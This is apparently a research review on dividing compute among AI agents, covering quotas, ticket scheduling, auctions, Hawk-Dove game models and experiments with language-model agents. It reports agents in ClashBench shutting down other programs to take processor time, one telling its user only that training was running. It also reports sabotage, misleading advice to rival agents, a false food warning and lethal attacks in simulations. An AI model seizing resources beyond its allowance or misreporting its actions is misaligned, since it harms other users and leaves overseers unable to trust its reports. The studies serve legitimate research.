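A quota is the maximum that a user's agents may consume. Agents that stay within separate quotas are not rivals, so any contest happens earlier, when the operator sets the quotas. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Google in which users bid for quotas. A simulated clock auction raises prices until demand no longer exceeds supply, and the final price of each resource is the same for all users. Because the quotas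 last a long time, users can respond to high prices by redesigning their jobs.

Priority classes resemble the Hawk-Dove outcome in which the richer party takes everything and the poorer yields. On many systems, a high-priority job can interrupt a low-priority one. The low-priority job cannot block the interruption, so there is no fight, but it may lose unsaved work. If an hour of compute is worth one unit and the interruption destroys half an hour of work, half a unit is lost. A warning that gives the job time to save its progress avoids most of this loss.

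Operators of language models often measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If ten agents share a token budget, one can use it all up without breaking any rule, leaving the other nine unable to work. Separate budgets prevent this because each agent can exhaust only its own.

### When the operator can only correct violations

Some systems have rules that agents can break. The agents in *ClashBench* that shut down other programs had the permissions to do so. The operator of such a system can still discourage seizures by reversing some of them afterwards.

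Gibaud and Weibull add this kind of enforcement to their Hawk-Dove model. When a Hawk takes an opportunity from a Dove, the Dove may go to court. On average, the Hawk has to give the Dove a share *a* of the opportunity's value v, and keeps (1 − *a*)v. Fights between two Hawks never go to court.

Playing Hawk instead of Dove now gains (1/2 − *a*)v against a Dove. Against a Hawk, it gains the same amount minus c/2, because a Dove would have received compensation. If the other party plays Hawk with probability x, the two moves are equally good when

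(1/2 − *a*)v = xc/2, which gives x = (1 − 2*a*)v/c.

At *a* = 0.5, taking everything yields no more than sharing, and no agent plays Hawk. The table shows the effect of weaker enforcement with v = 10, c = 20 and δ = 0.1.

| Share *a* that the Dove recovers | Hawk rate | Encounters with a fight | Average wealth, by the formula | Value of v at which everyone plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50 | 20 |
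| 0.1 | 40% | 16% | 68 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 6% | 87.5 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 1% | 98 | 100 |

Cooperation still falls as opportunities become more valuable, but more slowly. With *a* = 0.4, an opportunity has to be worth five times the loss from a fight before sharing disappears. The dip in average wealth also disappears once *a* reaches 0.25, and any increase in v then makes the population richer, even though it also leads to more fights. An operator can therefore prevent abundance from making agents poorer without reversing most seizures.

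Gibaud and Weibull simulated the case in the last row. Enforcement raised average wealth from about 52 to about 95 and median wealth from about 35 to about 64. The standard deviation rose from about 67 to about 99, but its ratio to the average fell from 1.3 to 1.0. They are referring to this ratio when they write that the law reduces inequality.

These figures exclude the cost of enforcement. A cost of 1 per encounter would lower long-run average wealth by 10, since δ is 0.1. In the simulation, enforcement is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about 4.3 per encounter, or 43% of each opportunity's value.

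The court in this model both takes from the Hawk and compensates the Dove. An operator could choose to do just one, and the payoffs imply that taking from the Hawk has the larger effect. With *a* = 0.4, the Hawk rate falls from 50% to 17% if the Hawk pays a fine that nobody receives, but only to 36% if the operator compensates the Dove and lets the Hawk keep everything. Compensation discourages Hawks only indirectly, by making yielding more attractive.

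Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the seizure. In the case described at the start, the agent that shut down another program told its user only that training was running. An operator would therefore need its own record of which agent stopped which job.

### Tickets instead of effort

A scheduler that prevents seizures still needs a rule for dividing the processor. In *Lottery Scheduling*, Waldspurger and Weihl (1994) proposed giving each job a number of tickets. The scheduler repeatedly draws a ticket at random and runs the job that holds it for a short time. If one agent's job has 60 tickets and another's has 40, the first wins 60% of the draws on average. This is the ratio form with m = 1 and tickets in place of effort.

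In Hirshleifer's contests, however, a party can use its effort only once. Waldspurger (1995), in *Lottery and Stride Scheduling*, explains that a ticket is more like a steady income than like money, because its holder can enter it in every draw. An agent gains nothing by holding tickets back, so it does not have to decide how hard to compete. Two equal rivals in a contest with m = 1 waste half the prize, a loss that two equal ticket holders avoid.

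If users pay for tickets in this system, the richer agent is more likely to win each slice of processor time. Its advantage doesn't grow, though, because winning brings no new tickets. When the richer agent has nothing to run, the poorer one gets the whole processor, which a fixed quota would not allow.

Random draws are fair only over many slices. An agent with 60% of the tickets can expect to win 6 of the next 10 slices, but the actual number will typically differby about 1.5. Over 1,000 slices the typical difference is about 15, a much smaller fraction of the total. Waldspurger also developed stride scheduling, which produces the same shares without random draws. Each job waits between turns for a time inversely proportional to its tickets, so the agent with 60% of the tickets runs in exactly three of every five slices.

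#### Protection against extra copies

An agent that could create tickets could take over the processor. Waldspurger calls such inflation "a form of theft" because it reduces the value of everyone else's tickets. His solution is to give each user a separate currency.

In his example, Alice has 3,000 base tickets and Bob has 2,000. Alice issues 300 tickets in her own currency, each worth 10 base tickets. She gives 200 to one task and 100 to another, so they get 40% and 20% of the processor. Bob's single task gets the remaining 40%. If Alice starts a third task and issues another 300 tickets for it, each of her tickets is then worth 5 base tickets. Her first two tasks get 20% and 10%, the new one gets 30%, and Bob's still gets 40%.

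Copying an agent therefore brings its owner no extra processor time, as long as the operator gives base tickets to users rather than to individual agents and can tell when several accounts belong to the same user.

### Claims that cost nothing

A ticket system doesn't settle who decides how many tickets each job should get. Lai's *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* gives an example in which Alice has twice Bob's share because she normally has twice as much work. When Alice is only running routine maintenance and Bob has a customer waiting, it would be better if Alice gave way, but she has no reason to. If users can set their own weights, which work like tickets, each has an incentive to claim the maximum for every task.

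An exaggerated claim resembles a Hawk move with c = 0, since a user risks nothing by making one. Lai simulated ten users sharing one processor. Their tasks differed in value, and a task that missed its deadline was worthless. When users honestly set each task's weight to its value, the total benefit stayed high even under heavy demand. When they all claimed the maximum weight, the total benefit was high only while demand was low, and it fell to zero once demand exceeded capacity, because the processor was working on so many tasks at once that none finished in time.

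Lai then gave every user one credit per second, let them save credits, and divided the processor in proportion to what they spent. This gave users a reason to save credits for their most valuable tasks, and the benefit was as high as with honest users. Lai calls these results preliminary. The simulated users followed a fixed spending rule, so the simulation doesn't show whether a cleverer user could exploit the system.

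### Two bidders with unequal budgets

Bidding makes claims costly. Suppose an operator gives each of two agents a share of an hour equal to its bid divided by the sum of both bids. The whole hour is worth $8 to each agent, and part of the hour is worth proportionally less. An agent that bids w<sub>1</sub> against a bid of w<sub>2</sub> gains

8w<sub>1</sub>/(w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>) − w<sub>1</sub>.

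This is the same payoff as in the ratio form with m = 1, which *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) calls a lottery contest. As in the earlier contests with m = 1, each agent spends a quarter of the prize's value, here $2, if it can afford to.

| Value of the hour and budgets | Bids | Shares of the hour | Agents' net gains | Paid to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
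| $8; budgets of $10 and $5 | $2 and $2 | 50% and 50% | $2 and $2 | $4 |
| $8; budgets of $10 and $1 | $1.83 and $1 | 65% and 35% | $3.34 and $1.83 | $2.83 |
| $80; budgets of $10 and $5 | $10 and $5 | 67% and 33% | $43.33 and $21.67 | $15 |
| $8; 10 and 1 credits with no other use | 10 and 1 credits | 91% and 9% | $7.27 and $0.73 | 11 credits |

The larger budget matters only when the poorer agent's budget is too small for the best bid, as in the second and third rows. The same is true in a fight over a prize from outside.

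In the last row, the agents bid with credits instead of dollars, and they can spend the credits only on this hour. Neither has a reason to save any, so both bid everything and split the hour in proportion to their budgets. Differences in wealth therefore matter more when a company gives its agents expiring credits than when the agents bid with real money.

#### Where the payment goes

An agent bids as much as it would have spent on fighting, since its incentives are the same. Fighting effort is lost, whereas someone receives the bid. In each of the first three rows, the agents' gains and the operator's revenue add up to the full value of the hour. If the agents in the first row had spent $4 worth of computation on repeated requests, they would have wasted half of the hour's value.

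Bitcoin mining follows the same formula but uses up what the miners put in, mainly electricity and equipment. He and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that a single cryptocurrency transaction uses about 80,000 times as much energy as a credit card transaction.

Bids can also increase supply. *Incentive Engineering* argues that if the price of processor time rises well above the cost of adding processors, owners can profit by adding more. A fight between agents gives owners neither that revenue nor a price showing that expansion would be profitable. Bidding can waste compute too, because agents may use it to work out their own bids and predict others' bids.

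### How much strategic bidding can lose

When both agents value the hour equally, how they divide it doesn't affect the total value. Suppose instead that the hour is worth $8 to one agent and $4 to the other. The total would be highest if the first agent got the whole hour, but in equilibrium it gets only two thirds. The total is then $6.67, or 83% of the maximum. The first agent doesn't bid more because a higher bid also raises the price of the share it already has.

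Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, prove that this effect reduces total benefit by at most 25% of its maximum, however many bidders there are. In equilibrium, the price equals each active bidder's marginal benefit from capacity multiplied by one minus its share.

The worst case has one large bidder, to whom the whole resource is worth 1, and a very large number of small ones, to whom it is worth 1/2. Each small bidder's share is close to zero, so the price settles at 1/2. The large bidder stops when

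1 × (1 − share) = 1/2,

which gives it half the resource. Its half is worth 1/2 and the other half is worth 1/4, so the total is 3/4 instead of 1. With only two bidders, the same formulas give a maximum loss of about 17%.

The proof assumes that more capacity always helps, that each additional unit helps no more than the one before, that users can express their benefit in money, and that the bidders have reached a Nash equilibrium. Frank Kelly had earlier shown that no benefit would be lost if bidders ignored their own effect on the price. Johari and Tsitsiklis build on that result, and they also extend the 25% limit to users who need several resources at once, such as processor time and memory.

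The assumption about additional units fails for jobs that need the full hour, because splitting the hour leaves them all unfinished. The operator can avoid this by treating the bids as lottery tickets for the full hour. Each agent's average benefit is then proportional to its chance of winning, so the 25% limit again applies on average.

#### Limited budgets

Johari and Tsitsiklis also set no limit on what users can pay. Feldman, Lai and Zhang, in *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters*, study users who divide a fixed budget among several machines. The worst case is then much worse, because the guaranteed share of the maximum benefit shrinks with the square root of the number of users, halving when there are four times as many.

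Their simulations were more encouraging. Users reached at least 90% of the maximum benefit within five rounds of adjusting bids, and the least satisfied user got at least 65% as much benefit as the most satisfied one. However, Feldman and colleagues gave everyone the same budget in this analysis, and they explain that a user with an extremely large budget could make the outcome very inefficient or unfair. Their results therefore don't show how well proportional bidding would work among agents of very unequal wealth.

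#### Ability to pay and need

Even a perfectly efficient auction can be objectionable, because it measures benefit by what users would pay. Suppose a hospital's agent needs the hour to sort urgent scans but has $1 left in its budget, while a film studio's agent would pay $8 to finish a visual effect sooner. By this measure, the studio should get the whole hour.

An operator can reduce this problem by issuing equal credits instead of accepting money. A user with ten urgent jobs still gets as many credits as a user with none, but users can save their credits to get more compute when they need it most, which a fixed equal share would not allow.

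### Markets among agents

Miller and Drexler's *Markets and Computation* goes further than auctions for a single processor. It proposes that processors and storage have owners, who charge the programs that use them. Those programs pass the cost on to the programs or people they serve. Miller and Drexler argue that a central scheduler can't take full account of how important each job is, because that information is spread among thousands of programmers and their software. Prices would summarise the information, and a high price for processor time would give a program a reason to leave that time to more valuable jobs.

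*Incentive Engineering* describes how to sell processor time. Drexler and Miller compare simply running the highest bidder's job to trying to "auction wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd", because a program that bids too low never runs and so can't raise its bid.

The proposed auction for computing time uses bids that rise automatically. If the going price is 10 and a program's bid starts at 2 and rises by 1 per minute, the program waits about eight minutes. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so a program can bid what the time is worth to it and has no reason to guess what others will offer. If every program uses the default strategy, a bid that starts at zero and rises at the fastest rate, they take turns.

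This auction resembles a very decisive contest because a slightly higher bid wins the whole slice. But only the winner pays, so losing bidders waste nothing. Rising bids also limit the power of wealth, because a poorer program that can afford the price will eventually get its turn.

*Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) describes a working market for idle processor time on a network of workstations, with money acting as a form of priority. But 17 years after the first proposals for such markets, Lai noted that no system for allocating compute through a market was commercially or freely available.

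#### Equal budgets for unequal agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) revives the idea for AI agents. It proposes giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for computing power, datasets and high-priority slots. The proposal draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered such an auction fair if it passes the "envy test", meaning that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

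Suppose two users have 100 credits each. One has a job due today and buys the only available daytime hour for 80. The other has a long job that can wait, and buys two night-time hours for 40 each. Both have 20 credits left, and neither would want to swap hours with the other.

Tomašev and colleagues discuss several weaknesses of their proposal. Equal budgets don't make agents equally good at bidding, and they cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. People without agents would have no say in the auction. Agents that trade faster than humans can react might also cause sudden crashes, as automated trading is thought to have done on the US stock market in 2010. A separate currency could help keep a crash among agents from spreading to the rest of the economy, but only if the operator restricts how freely users can exchange it for ordinary money.

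Another problem is that a user who saves credits for months could spend them all at once and leave others with almost no compute. Lai suggests that the operator could redistribute credits from rich users to poor ones, but users would then have less reason to save credits for when they need compute most.

#### The cost of trading

Prices that change constantly also make it hard for users to plan. Waldspurger warns that auctions can be unexpectedly volatile and that bidding takes too much computation for small tasks. Lai suggests auctioning reservations for a fixed share of a processor, which would make costs predictable but leave capacity idle whenever the holder doesn't use it.

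Miller and Drexler themselves expected markets to have limits. They cited the economist Ronald Coase, who explained that companies exist partly because negotiating every task separately would cost too much. They argued that programs would form similar groups, which would trade with each other but allocate resources internally by simple rules. Two colleagues' agents that need a processor for a few seconds would therefore do better with a queue, while an auction could be worthwhile for a month on a large cluster.

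## What experiments with AI agents show

Most experiments with AI agents have varied supply relative to demand, and several found that agents do more harm when supply is short. In an early experiment, Leibo and co-authors (2017) let two agents collect apples in a simulated field. The agents contained no language model and learned by trial and error. Each could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the field, and they attacked more when apples were scarce.

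In GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, language models manage a shared resource such as a fishery or a pasture. The agents can't attack each other, but whatever one takes is unavailable to the rest. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of models sustained the resource, mostly because the others failed to work out the long-term consequences of what they took.

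### A reserve that renews itself

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) measured how scarce a shared resource has to be before agents deplete it. Four copies of one model each managed the electricity of a simulated site. Each site had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needed 10 kWh at night, so even if every site stored its whole surplus, the four together were 11 kWh short per round. The agents could request electricity from a shared reserve, add to the reserve, or cut their own consumption, but they couldn't communicate or attack each other. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to keep its own supply running and a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily could reduce the reserve's future capacity.

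The reserve holds up to 60 kWh. If it contains S, it grows each day by

rS(1 − S/60),

where r is the renewal rate. Growth is fastest when the reserve is half full, at 15r. The researchers changed only r. At r = 0.917 the reserve can replace up to 13.75 kWh per round, so demand is 0.8 times the peak renewal. At r = 0.611 it can replace only 9.17 kWh, and demand is 1.2 times the peak.

The table gives the reserve gap averaged over ten runs of 24 rounds each. The gap in a round is how far the reserve was below half full, as a fraction of the half-full level. The average is 0 if the reserve never fell below half and 1 if it was always empty.

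| Demand divided by peak renewal | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

At a ratio of 1.2, the agents nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. More than 90% of the resulting shortage came in the second half of the run, so the agents mostly damaged their own later supply.

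The models could have avoided this, because the best common policy that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated for all four sites kept the gap at zero in every condition. At a ratio of 1.2, the sites together needed to save about 1.8 kWh of the 40 they used each night. The researchers also calculated that purely self-interested agents would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, they would deplete it, with gaps of 0.36 and 0.58 at the two scarce settings. The models therefore behaved like self-interested agents that were also impatient, and self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion.

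Agents that took 11 kWh every round, whatever the supply, would also produce the sharp change at a ratio of 1, so the change doesn't mean that scarcity made the models greedier. The models failed by adjusting too little to a shortage. At a ratio of 1.2, agents taking a constant 11 kWh would empty the reserve in round 10, by the renewal formula and ignoring wear on the reserve. The models took between 14 and 20 rounds on average, so they either held back a little or used up their own batteries first.

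At a ratio of 1.2, a higher reasoning effort setting cut Gemini's gap from 0.46 to 0.10 but made no significant difference to the other two models. All three are inexpensive models, tested with a single prompt and only in groups where every agent ran the same model.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends GovSim by letting five agents write their own rules. The agents can harm each other directly, because the rules can fine members who take too much, move resources between members, or exile someone. When the resource was abundant, self-government raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the harvest could not support all five. Agents with stored resources were much less willing to exile anyone, so background wealth reduced harm, as it does in Grossman and Mendoza's model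 of people close to starvation. However, a single sentence of framing also changed how readily the agents sacrificed each other.

### Cheaper tokens and fewer jobs

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) varied two other kinds of abundance, the energy agents needed to run and the number of opportunities. The agents were five small open models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, that used energy for every token they generated. They earned energy by answering exam questions, called jobs, worth 200, 500 or 800 units each. An agent without energy shut down until another agent donated some. Agents were instructed to maximise their own energy in the competitive version and the group's total in the cooperative version. Each setting had five runs of 30 days.

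In the baseline, larger models lost more energy per token. Hansen and colleagues then set the same low rate for every model, which cut the energy lost per token by half for the smallest models and by two thirds for the largest. Agents with cooperative goals stopped making donations, while those with competitive goals had made none in the baseline either. Under cooperative goals, the two largest models had received 59 donations over five baseline runs, nearly all the donations made, because they kept running out of energy. At the lower rate, no agent shut down, so none needed reviving. The end of donations therefore doesn't show that abundance made the agents less cooperative.

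Collisions, in which several agents attempt the same job on the same day, became more frequent. Hansen and colleagues suggest that agents with plenty of energy may be less careful to avoid them. But cheap tokens also kept more agents active. In the competitive baseline, the two largest models shut down after 14 and 5 days on average, leaving fewer agents to collide. The table compares the reported collisions with an estimate of how many would occur if every agent picked its jobs at random, based on how often each agent was active and attempted a job.

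| Setting | Collisions per run, competitive | By chance | Collisions per run, cooperative | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.8 | 11 | 8.6 | 9 |
| Cheaper tokens | 19.2 | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
| Half as many jobs | 17.2 | 18 | 10.0 | 14 |
| No discussion before choosing | 21.0 | 17 | 21.4 | 18 |

Chance accounts for the whole increase in collisions when tokens became cheaper, and for the increase when Hansen and colleagues halved the number of jobs. Collisions clearly exceeded the chance level only when there was no discussion, probably because several agents were drawn to the same jobs and had no way to divide them up.

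When agents collide on a job, those that answer correctly split the reward equally, like two Doves, and the group loses only the tokens spent on duplicate work. Sabotage is closer to a Hawk move. In one setting, an agent could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. One model did so four times under competitive goals, and no other agent did. However, sabotage used up the agent's turn and earned it nothing, so these agents had little reason to try it. Under competitive goals, they more often advised several others to attempt the same job while planning to do something else themselves, which was also selfish but required less sacrifice than sabotage.

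Scarcity did less damage than Hansen and colleagues had expected. With half as many jobs, the three smallest models stayed active throughout every competitive run. Under cooperative goals, two of them earned more per unit of energy than they had with the full number of jobs, possibly because they had fewer jobs to consider. The results varied widely between runs, and with only five runs per setting, small differences may be noise.

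### When agents can kill

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation in which agents had much more to gain from aggression. They move around a grid, lose energy with every step and die when it runs out. They can eat, share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt describes these actions but doesn't give the agents a goal.

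In the harshest version, two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent loses one unit per step even when it stays still, so taking all of the other's energy only postpones its own death. The table shows how often agents attacked or shared, and how often they attacked after the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

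| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |

Two smaller GPT models never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are exceptions.

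All of these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the added sentence and in one of six with it. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

The trials don't isolate the effect of scarcity because none of them gave the same two agents plenty of food. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also sometimes attacked in larger simulations with food. The rules don't list any risk to the attacker, so the cost of losing, c, is at most small. With c that small, the Hawk-Dove model predicts attacks whether or not food is scarce, but most of the language models attacked less than it predicts.

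*TerraLingua* (2026) studies language-model agents that forage, reproduce and leave each other written messages. The agents were more aggressive and territorial when food was plentiful than in any other condition, which is the opposite of what the scarcity results might suggest. Both behaviours were still uncommon, and agents shared energy in every condition. One agent posted a false warning that food was sparse in the south, reasoning that this would keep others out of its way. The comparison doesn't show whether the agents fought because each patch of food was worth more, because well-fed agents had enough energy to fight, or for some other reason.

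Conflict also depends on what agents can see. Gibaud and Weibull's extended model predicts fewer fights when wealth is visible, because the poorer party yields. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports a simulation in which attacks instead almost tripled when agents could see their neighbours' stocks. Agents that could not see them rarely attacked anyone, yet 39 of the 48 runs in that condition ended with nearly all agents dead. Visibility left the average survival rate unchanged at 55%, but it roughly doubled the number of runs that ended in coexistence. This held at every resource level. Counting only attacks would therefore have been misleading about which condition was better.

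### Crowding without fighting

Agents can also waste a larger supply without hostility if they all try to use the same part of it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this with recent models in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Sixteen agents each had to complete one job on either of two simulated servers before a deadline. Server A was down at first and then recovered, but an outdated status report still listed it as unavailable. If too many agents chose the same server, a lottery decided whose jobs ran, and this crowding was the only way agents could harm each other.

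The first obstacle was that agents didn't look for the new capacity. In one test, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 were not told that server A could recover, and they didn't try it in any of their 1,152 decisions. A 69-word explanation of how it could recover led them to try it only when the status report also made clear how old its information was. Haiku then chose server A 99% of the time and Luna 58%.

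The second obstacle appeared once the agents had proof that server A worked. Nine agents remained, with one round to go. Server A could run six jobs and server B two, so the group could complete eight. If all nine chose A, only six jobs would run.

| Model | Requests to server A | Jobs completed, out of a possible 8 | Jobs completed when each agent also saw a different random number |
|---|---|---|---|
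| GPT-6 Luna | 215 of 216 | 6.0 | Almost unchanged |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 216 of 216 | 6.0 | Almost unchanged |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 216 of 216 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 212 of 216 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | About a third | 4.9 | 7.4 |

Opus's result in the last column is hard to interpret because it refused a third of the requests in that condition.

Ezaki and colleagues calculated that agents choosing independently would do best if each picked server A 74% of the time, and that they would then complete 7.4 jobs on average. In the Nash equilibrium, they would pick it 81% of the time. Four of the five models almost always picked it. Telling Haiku how many agents were competing made no difference.

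This is also a problem for the Hawk-Dove prediction, because a Hawk rate of v/c requires agents to mix their moves in the right proportion. Identical agents with identical prompts may instead all play Dove and share everything until v passes some threshold, then all switch to Hawk and fight over everything.

The random numbers helped because they gave the copies a reason to act differently, even though the prompt didn't explain what the numbers were for. When all nine copies of Sol received the same number, they completed 5.1 jobs, fewer than with no number, because whole groups sometimes moved to the smaller server together.

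The harm from crowding depends on supply relative to demand. When only six jobs were left, or when there was an extra round to run the jobs in, Luna and Haiku lost nothing by crowding onto server A. A larger supply therefore helps most when there is enough for everyone to make the same choice.

#### Small models and a hard limit

Johnson (2026) also varied supply relative to demand in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. They ran on very small, old language models of the kind that might fit on a cheap device. Each model predicted the next attendance figure from a list of recent ones, without reasoning about the game, and a program turned that prediction into a probability of requesting access.

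Johnson compared these agents with a population that tossed weighted coins so that average demand matched capacity. When there was room for fewer than four agents, the coin-tossers overloaded the resource least. With more room, agents that had different models and adjusted to their results did best, and overloads almost disappeared. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to agents determines whether sophistication helps.

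The benefit under abundance comes partly from agents' caution. In the version where agents also formed groups, only three or four typically requested access even when there was room for more, so they avoided overloads by leaving capacity unused.

Johnson also reports that some agents profited from scarcity. When the resource had room for only one agent, it was overloaded 91.5% of the time, yet the agents that followed their model's prediction won 84% of rounds. The scoring gives a point to agents that stay away from an overloaded resource, and nobody can win by using it in those rounds. At least nine tenths of these wins therefore came from staying away, which gave the agents none of the resource.

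In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) used the same scoring with larger models, which knew the capacity and could explain their choices. With four agents and room for two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents choosing by coin toss would overload it in 31%. The comparison between larger and smaller models is uncertain because the runs differed in other ways.

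The prompt made a larger difference than the model. Mori and Johnson tested groups of three agents sharing a resource with room for one. Groups whose prompts described them as cautious overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, while groups whose prompts described them as optimistic did so in 89%. An operator who saw only one of these groups could reach very different conclusions about how AI agents handle scarcity, depending on which group it was.

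### Bidding and the size of the stakes

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) is the study closest to Hirshleifer's contests. Two copies of Gemini Pro bid for a resource, and each received a share equal to its fraction of the total bids, which is the ratio form with m = 1. The whole resource was worth 2 to each agent, so in equilibrium each would bid a quarter of that, or 0.5, and gain 0.5.

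The agents settled at this equilibrium when prompted to maximise their gain in the current round only. Another prompt included the number of rounds, ten, an explanation that both would gain if they lowered their bids together, and advice to match low bids and punish high ones. In one run with this prompt, the first agent bid 0.1 and the second 0.2. The first received only a third of the resource but gained 0.57, more than at the equilibrium, and kept its bid low to try to get the other to do the same. If both bid 0.1, each would gain 0.9.

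The agents had thus learned a cooperative strategy mostly from the prompt. Yao and colleagues found that when the prompt mentioned several rounds but gave no such advice, agents changed their actions slowly and the results depended on how they happened to start. Cooperation also failed in larger groups when agents could see only the total of all bids, not each agent's bid.

Lower bids save compute only if the bids are effort spent on fighting rather than payments to an operator. Yao and colleagues didn't vary the value of the resource or limit the agents' budgets, so their study can't show whether agents waste the same share of a larger prize, as the ratio form predicts. Whether people and models fight equally hard in such contests is also an open question. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed 15 comparisons between language models and people in strategic games and found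 none that used a Tullock contest.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) varied the stakes in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by multiplying the payoffs by a constant. In theory this shouldn't change behaviour, just as multiplying both v and c by ten leaves the Hawk rate unchanged. But the agents defected often when the payoffs were a tenth of their normal size, and behaved similarly at normal and high payoffs. One model, Mistral Large, instead defected more as payoffs rose. Switching the prompt from English to Vietnamese often reversed which models were more cooperative. If agents respond to the size of the numbers themselves, an experiment that raises v would have to separate that response from the effect of v/c.

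Differences between models are just as large. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports that cooperation varied 48-fold across those models. Teo's own experiments used one family, Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In a game where people typically contribute less to a common fund each round, these models kept their contributions steady or raised them. They also didn't defect in the last round, whereas the models in Affonso's study did.

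Teo's results suggest that agents don't revise their behaviour in response to what happens. If so, a population will drift towards a stable mixture of Hawks and Doves only if users replace the agents that do badly.

### Agents in use

Incidents outside the laboratory are harder to interpret because nobody controls how much compute is available. The trading bots described earlier are the best-measured case of deployed software competing for shared computation, but they follow fixed rules and contain no language model. Agents in *ClashBench* often shut down other programs to free up a processor, but this was in a test environment with realistic tasks.

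In both cases, the side that took the compute risked little. This fits the prediction that a low c encourages aggressive use, but neither case shows what happens when the opportunity becomes more valuable and the risk stays the same.

### Opportunity value and wealth

None of the language-model experiments described here raises v while holding c fixed, and in none of them does an agent's wealth determine whether it wins a fight. The table shows what the main experiments changed instead.

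| Study | What the researchers changed | What an agent risks by taking more | Who gets the resource if several want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | How fast the reserve renews itself | A shortage later, for everyone | Each gets the same fraction of its request |
| Hansen and colleagues | The price of tokens; the number of jobs | The tokens it spends on the job | All who answer correctly, in equal parts |
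| Masumori and Ikegami | Whether there is food | Retaliation, if the other survives | The attacker |
| Ezaki and colleagues | The capacity of a server | A wasted attempt | The winners of an even lottery |
| Johnson | The capacity of a resource | One point | All of them if there is room; if not, only agents that stayed away score |
| Yao and colleagues | The prompt | Its bid | Each bidder, in proportion to its bid |

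Two studies come close to testing Hirshleifer-style conflict among AI agents. Affonso's games include two versions of the prisoner's dilemma that differ only in the reward for defecting against a cooperator, which is 5 in one and 7 in the other. But defecting is the better move in both versions whatever the other player does, so standard theory predicts no change in behavior. Borah's simulation makes agents unequal by giving one of them the right to take everything left in a shared pool. That agent's power comes from a rule, so the simulation doesn't test whether being richer helps.

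A simple, direct test would have pairs of agents that have never met choose at the same time whether to claim or share an hour of compute, with the loser of a fight forfeiting 4 units. If the hour is worth 1, 2, 3 or 5 units, the basic model predicts that agents will claim it (play Hawk) 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, respectively. To have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 50% from one of 75%, researchers would need about 58 independent choices at each value, roughly ten times the number of trials Masumori and Ikegami seem to have run. They would also have to repeat the test with several models and differently worded prompts.

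The researchers could test the effect of wealth by giving the two agents visible budgets of 40 and 30 units and letting the richer one win 73% of fights, as in the difference form with λ = 0.1. At v = 2, the model predicts that the richer agent always takes the hour and the poorer one always yields. If the agents ignored their budgets and played as equals, a quarter of the encounters would end in a fight.
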